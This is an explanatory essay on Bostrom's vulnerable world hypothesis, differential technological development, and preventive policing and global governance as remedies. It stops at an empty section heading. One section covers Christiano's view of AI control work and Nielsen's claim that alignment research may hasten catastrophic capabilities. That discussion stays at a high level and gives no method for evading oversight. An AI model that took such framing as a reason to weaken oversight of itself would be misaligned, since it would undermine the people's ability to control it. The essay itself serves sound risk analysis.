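# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the limits of differential technological development

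## What a vulnerable world is, and what differential development tries to do

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and coordinating states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and defined it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In the same paper, he endorses his older idea of differential technological development (differential development for short), which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

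The underlying worry is older than either term. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early expression of it to a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell asked whether a scientific society can last or is bound to destroy itself.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because nobody can un-invent anything.

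Most inventions so far have been what Bostrom calls white balls, meaning beneficial ones. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, a judgement about history that he illustrates more than he proves.

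A black ball destroys civilization "by default", meaning that it does so if the world stays organized roughly as it is now. A different political order or a later protective invention might prevent the disaster. The technology must also destroy the civilization that invented it, so the European ships and weapons that ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia do not count. The nearest historical cases are local ones, such as Easter Island, whose people may have caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests.

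Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough that scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies could in principle be black balls, though his main example is a weapon.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later established that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his thought experiment, Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

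Szilard's first problem is secrecy. Few physicists will stop publishing on chain reactions unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea to more people. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had earlier defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Even if the physicists kept quiet, the secret would not last long, because advances in physics would bring the method within reach of any inventive science student.

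Suppose that Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, as he really did, and that the two persuade President Roosevelt to act. The US government actually responded by building the bomb, but in the thought experiment it bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The ban faces enormous legal and political challenges because the government cannot explain it publicly without giving away the secret. Even if the ban survives, the government has to close university physics departments and force out staff and students, who are left wondering what the secret danger is. Some of them work it out. Some of those tell colleagues to impress them, and someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the secret. Government employees accidentally reveal details, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

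Bostrom adds that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of n people has an independent chance p of publishing, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 physicists and a 1% chance for each, that is about 95%.

Once the method is public, the remaining option is to confiscate the ingredients. Civilization cannot do without metal. A government could ban glass production and seize window panes, but glass fragments would lie around for years, and people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and the curious destroy many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, while the authorities enforce the ban with informants, raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions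 fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to assemble a bomb. If civilization later recovers, people still have the knowledge or rediscover it.

None of this is evidence that such an easily made weapon exists, but the story shows how much the world's nuclear safety has depended on the physical fact that nuclear weapons require scarce materials. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no non-state group has ever had one. Treaties deserve part of the credit, but they had scarce materials to control. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that it proved impossible to keep the general nuclear secrets but feasible to restrict raw materials, processes and key components. A weapon made from glass, metal and batteries could not have been controlled this way.

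### The exact claim

Put loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Put exactly, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is a world order with these features:

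1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly oppose the act.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
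3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from perceived self-interest, such as money, power or comfort. A few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of an authority above states. Bostrom's notion also includes states' incomplete control over the people within them, and treats both as matters of degree. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. A society can survive that failure rate when each murderer kills one or two people, but not if each could destroy a city.

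"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is more than a billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

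Bostrom also describes a stricter version, limited to existential risk, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its potential. A person could reject this version and still accept the ordinary one, since a catastrophe can kill a billion people and leave the survivors able to recover. Bostrom gives the ordinary version a lower threshold because he wants to know whether the danger could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and world order, and something far short of extinction might do that. He suggests that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

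Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and assigns it no probability, but he holds that the available evidence gives nobody good grounds for confidence that it is false. He also does not claim that civilization is doomed. Under his definition, a vulnerable world could still avoid catastrophe by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, which he calls stabilization. His general remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, though he leaves open whether it would be desirable overall.

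### Four ways to be vulnerable

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Hundreds of individuals might each destroy one city without coordinating, even though almost no individual could build hundreds of bombs and smuggle them into hundreds of cities.

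Ease and destructiveness therefore trade off against each other. Expected damage is roughly the number of people able to cause an incident, times the share of them willing to, times the harm that one incident does. If the harm per incident is very large, few incidents are enough, and the technology need not be especially easy to use. Bostrom works through some cases:

- If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable.
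- If a bulky bomb of a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a full year, it might not be. Terrorist groups would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape.
- If the same five people could in the same year make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, the world would be vulnerable again, because one success anywhere would be enough.

A Type-1 vulnerability can come from moderate harm that is extremely easy to cause, or from extreme harm that is only moderately easy to cause. The malicious actors in the biological case are realistic, since both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

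In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause destruction, even though destruction has not become easy. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, thanks partly to missile submarines that an enemy could not reliably find. If submarines had instead been easy to track, if one nuclear explosion could have wrecked other warheads over a wide area, and if nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond, the side that struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, or might have believed that it would. Fear alone could then have pushed both sides towards attack. These assumptions are somewhat realistic. Bostrom cites work by Lieber and Press which finds that better sensors, data processing and drones already threaten deterrence, especially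 for states with small arsenals.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and their combined actions cause devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might warm by 15 or 20°C this century instead of about 3°C, although no single driver or factory could cause it. Bostrom admits the example is strained. Carbon dioxide levels in the Cambrian period were about ten times today's, so complex life on such a sensitive planet would probably never have evolved far enough to burn coal. His more realistic alternative is chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat very strongly. Industry might have used them on a far larger scale, and their effect on the climate might have been delayed.

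Ordinary motives are enough to cause catastrophe in both Types 2a and 2b. Neither a general who fears that the enemy will fire first nor someone who drives to work has the very unusual values of a person who blows up a city at great personal sacrifice.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. Bostrom imagines a case he calls "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter until the planet is destroyed. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but their analysis could be wrong, as a well-known prediction about a nuclear test was. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield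 was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction.

Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been properly coordinated, because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, the case would fall under Type-2a, because rivalry would have been the cause.

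### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the easy nukes story, it opens when somebody discovers the trick with the glass and the battery. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It can also close through technological regress, if people lose the ability to make the bombs, although any remaining stockpile would still be dangerous. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom thinks protective technology against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

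Protective technology closes a vulnerability by removing the danger itself. Stabilizing the world against a vulnerability leaves the dangerous capability in existence but changes policing, governance or motives enough that nobody uses it to cause a catastrophe.

Much then depends on when adequate protection arrives. If it arrives after the destructive technology, the time between the two is a protection gap, which civilization has to get through by other means or by luck. If it arrives before, the time between them is a defensive lead. Differential development tries to lengthen the lead or, failing that, to shorten the gap.

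### The principle of differential development

Bostrom does not consider stopping all technological development a serious option. He defines technology so broadly that stopping it would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But he thinks people can sensibly forgo particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make bomb material easier to produce.

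Nick Bostrom stated the principle of differential technological development in a 2002 paper and quoted it again in 2019. It calls for efforts to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and to "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", especially those that lower existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The 2002 version concerned existential risk, and in 2019 he extended it to technologies that could devastate civilization without posing an existential risk. He would have researchers and funders stay away from bioweapons, hesitate before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, and put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

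Differential development is not necessarily futile even if every technology that can exist will eventually exist, because it can change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom himself has proposed something close to that premise, which Sandberg discusses as the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will in time obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, but it does not specify the order. Sandberg points out that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. Had they come earlier, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the New World, and the final list of inventions would have been the same.

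Bostrom also argues that timing matters because a delayed technology arrives in a different society, perhaps one better able to handle it. Even small delays count. If a dangerous technology imposes a significant risk every month until defences are ready, bringing it forward by a month adds a month of that risk. The same reasoning applies when a scientist says that somebody else will make the discovery anyway, since the scientist's work may still bring it forward. If the work made no difference to the date, Bostrom replies, it would be a waste of time and money, and that would be reason enough to stop.

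The principle requires some foresight, but the simple urn allows none, since the colour of every ball is a surprise. Bostrom therefore adds that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. With real technologies, the record of such hints is mixed. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. By contrast, physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than a chemical explosive, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

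It is also possible, at least some of the time, to influence how fast a technology develops. Solar power is the usual example. It has had decades of deliberate support, and its price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number of panels shipped. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, generalize from low-emission energy to synthetic biology and AI. They conclude that it is sometimes viable to anticipate a technology's effects, and sometimes viable to change its timing relative to other technologies. They look for three kinds of technology to advance. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

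Sandberg sees a practical advantage in concentrating on protective technologies. Holding back a dangerous technology requires almost everyone to cooperate, since one defector can develop it, whereas a protective technology may need only one willing funder. But the protection may still be inadequate or arrive too late. Bostrom argues that where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage permanently, even a successful defensive lead only buys time.

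## Bostrom's argument that a defensive lead only buys time

Bostrom argues that differential development can help to "buy a little time" but does not "on its own" solve vulnerabilities that last. He calls an advantage for destruction permanent if it holds even at technological maturity, when capabilities are close to the highest level that could ever feasibly be achieved.

He does not spell out the reasoning, but the surrounding passage on giving up technologies supplies most of it. Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

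1. Technological development will continue, because stopping it everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.
2. Continued development may give people technologies that make devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
3. Differential development changes when technologies arrive and in what order. It does not change which technologies are possible, or how well the best defence does against the best attack.
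4. It can therefore deal with a vulnerability only if adequate protection is possible, and if people can develop it before the destructive technology or soon afterwards.
5. For some vulnerabilities, adequate protection may take far longer to develop than the destructive technology, or may be impossible.
6. A world that stays exposed to such a vulnerability, and stays in the default condition, will very probably suffer devastation.
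7. So differential development cannot by itself protect the world against these vulnerabilities.

Much of this is close to true by definition, because trying to develop protection faster cannot help if no adequate protection is possible. Bostrom's substantive claim is only that vulnerabilities with no adequate protection may exist.

If a defence is possible but takes longer to develop than the weapon, differential development could in principle still succeed. If the defence takes forty years longer, for example, holding the weapon back for forty years would be enough. But almost everyone able to build the weapon would have to cooperate for those four decades, which is a problem of global governance. If destruction still has the advantage over protection at technological maturity, no order of invention can provide permanent safety. A defence might arrive early and work against the first weapons,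 but better weapons would eventually overcome it.

### How strong the evidence is that protection lags

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the paper that contains the original principle, already describes a case in which protection would be slow to arrive. It considers molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines at the scale of molecules. In a mature form, this technology could produce self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter, and one malicious person could release them. Such robots seemed to Bostrom considerably easier to develop than a worldwide immune system against them, so he expected a "period of vulnerability". Governments would find the technology hard to control during that period because it would require neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories.

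Nobody has built the robots or the defence, so the comparison rests on Bostrom's judgement. His biological example is a real case, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The case shows that a genetic change can defeat an existing vaccine. It does not rule out a better vaccine, and it has no bearing on technological maturity. Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a permanent offensive advantage, and even for these Bostrom says only that protection may be impossible.

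The balance between attack and defence may also be less fixed than the argument assumes. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the laws of physics alone do not determine how dangerous an invention is. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on which antibodies existing immune systems can make. Earlier protective work can therefore determine whether a weapon is devastating at all. This gives differential development more scope to reduce risk, at least until technological maturity.

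### Why the plain urn leaves nothing to reorder

In the plain urn, people can choose how many balls to draw but not which kind. If each ball independently has a chance q of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)^n, whatever the order. The only way to reduce the risk is to draw fewer balls.

Bostrom gives the balls different textures, which lets people choose which kind to draw. If, to use invented numbers, 2% of rough balls and 0.1% of smooth balls are black, then fifty rough balls have a 64% chance of including a black one, compared with about 5% for fifty smooth balls. But if people will eventually draw every ball, drawing the smooth ones first only postpones the danger. The order matters permanently only if one ball changes what another does, as a vaccine changes what a virus can do.

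Elastic bands link some of the balls in Bostrom's urn, so drawing out one technology can pull another with it. Bostrom suggests that the urn must also be long and narrow, since some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. If a dangerous technology depends on an earlier one, people may be able to delay it by holding back the earlier one. But a protective technology can also bring out a dangerous one, as when vaccine makers and weapon makers use the same laboratory methods. Bostrom describes a crowd of prospectors reaching into the urn for gold, glory and citations. No one controls what they draw, so one careful funder has little influence over which technologies are developed.

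Experts can also misread the textures. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin coat of oxide. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they understood the chemistry, and by then they would know enough to start the fire easily, which would leave no time to prepare a defence.

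### A model of the protection gap

Some simple arithmetic shows how much time is worth. It is an illustration and not Bostrom's. Suppose that a destructive technology arrives, that adequate protection follows G years later, and that the risk of devastation in between is a constant λ per year. The chance of surviving the gap is then

exp(−λG).

At λ = 5%, civilization has a 61% chance of surviving a ten-year gap and 78% of surviving a five-year gap. If the gap never closes, the chance of survival falls below 1% within a century and tends to zero.

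Shortening the ten-year gap by one month raises the chance of survival by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, roughly 15% of humanity, that month saves about three million lives in expectation. This supports Bostrom's view that small changes in timing can be worth the effort.

The benefit is much smaller when the danger is extreme. Bostrom expects that if five semi-skilled people could make an agent that kills billions, civilization in the default condition would probably last only a few years. With λ at 50%, the chance of survival is 0.7% over ten years and 8% over five. Halving the gap from ten years to five makes survival about twelve times more likely but still leaves a 92% chance of disaster. Protection against such a danger has to arrive before the danger does, or very soon after.

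A constant λ is also unrealistic. Bostrom notes that a new technology may at first require special equipment and skill, and that an average person might not be able to master it for several years. If the yearly risk rose steadily from zero to 10% over ten years, the chance of surviving the decade would again be 61%, but the chance of surviving the first five years would be 88%. Shortening the gap would then remove its most dangerous years.

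To represent a lasting advantage for destruction, suppose that protection reduces the yearly risk from λ to μ without removing it. The chance of surviving T years, where T is longer than the gap, becomes

exp(−λG − μ(T − G)).

With λ at 5%, the chances of surviving a century are:

| Protection gap | No risk remains | 0.1% a year remains | 1% a year remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 55% | 25% |
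| 5 years | 78% | 71% | 30% |
| None | 100% | 90% | 37% |

Over long periods, the strength of the protection matters more than when it arrives. Protection that arrives on time but leaves a 1% yearly risk gives only a 37% chance of surviving the century, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. Strong protection after a ten-year gap does better over a century than weak protection with no gap.

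Delay can still be valuable if the world changes in the meantime. Suppose the world has a 2% yearly chance of achieving stabilization, by whatever means, and the destructive technology brings a 5% yearly risk of devastation. If the technology exists from the start, the chance that stabilization comes first is 2/(2 + 5), or 29%. If people delay the technology by twenty years, the chance rises to 52%. But if the yearly chance of stabilization is zero, the delay only postpones the catastrophe by twenty years. Even that has some value because, as Bostrom observes, many people would prefer an unavoidable catastrophe to come after they and their loved ones have died.

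### What a defensive lead does for each type of vulnerability

A defensive lead is most obviously useful against Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. The more harm each attack does, the better the protection has to be. Suppose a hundred people attack and a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attack. If each successful attack would destroy one city, the expected loss is one city, which is far short of civilizational devastation. If a single successful attack would kill billions, the defence still leaves a 63% chance of that happening. People also have to deploy the protection, not just invent it, before the technology spreads.

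In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause destruction, and a protective technology can strengthen that incentive. The Cold War superpowers could protect their ability to retaliate with submarines, or by putting enough missiles in hardened underground silos that some would survive a surprise attack. But Bostrom points out that such a large arsenal would also threaten the other side with a safe first strike. In a crisis, the other side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its own missiles.

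The alternatives had their own problems. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was very expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Road-mobile missile launchers were harder to hit, and they eventually brought some stability after the Soviet Union deployed them in 1985. Strategists trusted submarines most, perhaps wrongly. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

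Whether a technology is protective can depend on how many units a country has and what its rival fears. The most useful inventions for a Type-2a vulnerability either make a first strike pointless or help states check that others are keeping an agreement. Having defences first may not be enough. In 2002 Bostrom warned that even if defences against a limited nanotechnology attack came before the weapons, states could still race to build larger arsenals and have strong reasons to strike first. He noted that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had foreseen it.

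In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and a good substitute can sometimes solve the whole problem. In Bostrom's story of much worse global warming, he suggests imagining that clean energy is more expensive and technically harder than it really is, and that geoengineering cannot work. If cheap clean energy arrived before people came to depend on fossil fuels, the vulnerability might never arise. But Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into the harmful choice, so a safer technology that costs much more than its rival would need subsidies or laws behind it.

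Differential development faces the same incentive problem. Nielsen observes that many aspects of safety are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, and that markets supply too little of them. A company that develops a risky technology keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger. He thinks Bostrom leaves open how to align the market with differential development. He mentions one standard remedy, a tax on technologies that harm third parties. Such a tax requires a government, or an agreement among several governments if companies can move their work abroad. Differential development therefore depends on some of the coordination that the default condition lacks.

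Against a Type-0 vulnerability, the best defensive lead is knowledge, because people can't prepare for a danger they don't suspect. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might conceivably start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The report nevertheless called further work highly desirable, since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Better theory may reveal a hidden risk before a dangerous experiment, but only if somebody thinks of the right question.

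### Secrecy, scarce materials, deterrence and caution

Bostrom finds that none of several other partial measures is a general solution. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, since scientists elsewhere can rediscover what a government suppresses. The legal tools also have gaps. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US defence agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but the order does not bind an inventor who never applies for one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. But American agencies failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold some results on bird flu may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have.

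Bostrom admits that this record is biased, because a successful suppression might never become public. Sandberg considers secrecy somewhat more effective. He finds that American secrecy orders on patents appear to have kept technologies out of the public domain, and that they reduced further invention even after the government lifted them. This is evidence that secrecy can delay a technology, but not that it can suppress one indefinitely.

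Controlling materials works well when the ingredients are scarce, but it fails when they are as common as the glass, metal and batteries in the easy nukes story. Biology falls somewhere in between. Controlling access to dangerous pathogens became more important after the American anthrax attacks of 2001, and US institutions that handle them have to assess the staff who will have access. But a malicious person can look for a country with weaker rules. The rules also mainly cover samples of microbes, while information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

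Deterrence can stop people who care what happens to them. It cannot stop the apocalyptic residual, even if the police catch every perpetrator afterwards.

Caution helps mainly with Type-0 vulnerabilities, where an actor might cause a disaster by mistake. Even then, one careful laboratory achieves little if less careful ones soon acquire the same technology. Risk assessment reduces danger only if somebody acts on it, and it can add to the danger if attackers use it to learn what to try.

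Bostrom sets these measures aside and argues that changing people's motives would give only very partial protection, which leaves him with preventive policing and global governance. His elimination is in one sense complete by definition, because the hypothesis implies that, luck aside, civilization can avoid devastation only by stopping technological development or by changing the policing, global governance or motives that define the default condition.

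Protective technology is itself part of technological development. If adequate protection always arrived in time, no set of capabilities would make devastation extremely likely, and the hypothesis would be false. The hypothesis therefore implies that protection will fall short at some point. Bostrom's wording leaves unclear whether this would happen on every path that technology could take, or only on the path it would take if nobody steered it. If steering could avoid the problem, differential development might be enough by itself.

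Bostrom also tests the measures one at a time, and several imperfect measures may work much better together. If secrecy stops 90% of would-be attackers, material controls stop 90% of the rest, and deterrence stops 90% of those who remain, then ten out of 10,000 succeed. Civilization could survive ten attacks that each destroyed a building, but not ten that each killed a billion people. The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently, but a skilled attacker who is willing to die might both rediscover the secret and ignore the threat of punishment.

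Another option is to make civilization better at surviving an attack. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before nuclear weapons and might already have settled other worlds, which would greatly reduce the risk of extinction from nuclear war. Settling other worlds would help with the stricter version of the hypothesis, which concerns existential catastrophe, but not with the ordinary version, because a war that kills 15% of humanity counts as devastation even if a colony on Mars survives.

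The elimination therefore shows only that no single partial measure covers every possible black ball, which leaves open whether a combination would work against the black balls that actually exist, if there are any.

### A limit on scope rather than a retreat

Bostrom's remark about the limits of his own principle of differential technological development seems consistent with his earlier work, rather than a concession. In 2002 he already expected a period of vulnerability with nanotechnology, and he wrote of biology that there was "no guarantee that defense will always keep pace with offense". He does not treat protective technology as sufficient in either passage.

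Bostrom still recommends differential development in 2019. He suggests that it might be prudent to start stabilizing civilization with partial solutions and easy gains, such as strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and improving air filters. He wants funders to ask whether a line of research could reduce the skill that a bioterrorist needs. He adds that such measures cover only some scenarios and might protect against those only temporarily.

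Bostrom's remark is best read as a statement about the scope of differential technological development. In the 2019 paper, he looks for a general ability to withstand whatever comes out of the urn, which a list of particular protective inventions cannot provide. How much this limit matters in practice depends on how many real dangers are ones where protection takes a very long time or destruction has a lasting advantage, and Bostrom does not estimate that number.

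### Christiano on delaying the inevitable

Three years before Bostrom's paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI control, by which he means, roughly, getting AI systems to do what people want. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he wrote that the world will need to coordinate globally sooner or later, and that a solution to AI control only postpones that need. He called this "delaying the inevitable", but still thought the work likely to do a great deal of good.

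Under *Recent AI control posts*, Christiano's summary of his writing at the time, a reader quotes a passage of the article that presents the pessimistic side as a dilemma. Solving the control problem in advance will not matter if people get their house in order before they develop AI, nor will it matter if they never do, because they are doomed anyway. The dilemma omits the case in which people get their house in order after powerful AI arrives but before the next destructive technology does. In that case, solving the control problem could save them.

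Christiano had a reason to think the case realistic, since he says in the discussion that one of his main claims was that powerful AI would make coordination significantly easier. If he is right, solving the control problem keeps civilization alive for longer and also makes stabilization more likely each year. In his passage on differential development, Bostrom does not argue that a protective technology could itself help bring about the missing coordination.

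In the same discussion, Christiano imagines an arrangement that Bostrom does not consider when he eliminates the alternatives one by one. A single agency would control advanced manufacturing, including the production of computer chips and powerful computers. It would have to watch for groups of hundreds of people trying to build a rival industry, but it might not need to monitor everyone. This combines material controls with strong global governance and needs much less policing of individuals. Other participants called the idea a dystopia. It also would not protect against a weapon that one person could make from household materials.

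Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much work on aligning AI, though well intended, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, such technical work may not buy time at all, because solving the control problem could bring other destructive technologies sooner and leave people less time to coordinate.

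## Preventive policing and global governance as the general remedy, and the case against them

Bostrom argues that preventive policing and global governance, the two remedies left after he rules out the others, would together stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities, so that science and technology could safely continue even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. These remedies are attractive because they are general. A state that can stop nearly any attack does not need to know in advance which weapon someone will invent.

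### Which remedy fits which danger

Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as easy nukes, call for preventive policing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each of them destroyed a city, civilization would not survive, so the state has to detect their preparations and intervene before they act.

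When a single attack could kill billions, the police have to be almost perfect. Suppose that 8,000 people each make one attempt, and that the police have the same independent chance of stopping each one. If they stop 99.99% of attempts, the chance that nobody succeeds is only 45%. To raise that chance to 99%, they can miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

Type-2a vulnerabilities call for global governance. In the "safe first strike" scenario, the dangerous actors are states, and a state that perfectly controls its own population can still start a war. A global authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors with whatever powers they need, or it could keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, so the difficulty lies in creating that governance. Stronger domestic policing might even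 make the problem worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on the ability of modern governments to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

Most Type-2b vulnerabilities also need governance more than surveillance. If global warming were much worse, for example, emissions would still take time to build up, so a government could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. It would be harder to get enough states to adopt the rules, since each would rather leave the cuts to others. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mob that grows by killing everyone it meets who refuses to join, or a financial invention that makes organized crime far easier to expand. In those cases, states might need powers of social control that no state has ever had.

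Neither remedy obviously helps with Type-0 vulnerabilities, because by definition even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with the technology. Better governance would help only if it also improved their judgement.

Some dangers need both preventive policing and global governance. If one release of a biological agent could kill billions, every state would have to monitor its people closely enough to prevent it. A government might refuse because its constitution protects privacy, or because it values personal freedom too highly to agree. Bostrom compares such a state, however well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, because one malicious person there could kill people everywhere. If 195 states each had an independent 99% chance of keeping their safeguards working, the chance that all of them did would be about 14%. Somebody would therefore need the power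 to compel states that refused to monitor their people or failed to maintain their safeguards.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and audio. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most indoor spaces.

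To protect privacy, the system's software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both people and software watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have.

Bostrom also sketches milder versions. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tag, or the software might send an anonymous recording to a hundred random citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. A harsher policy, for a world without universal monitoring, would be to imprison anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1%, the state would lock up 99 innocent people for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would probably support something like this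 after attacks had ruined a few great cities.

Surveillance on this scale could also arrive without any such shock. People might accept one convenient form of monitoring after another until little remained private. Without either this gradual acceptance or a clear warning, there might never be enough political support for it.

### What the system would cost

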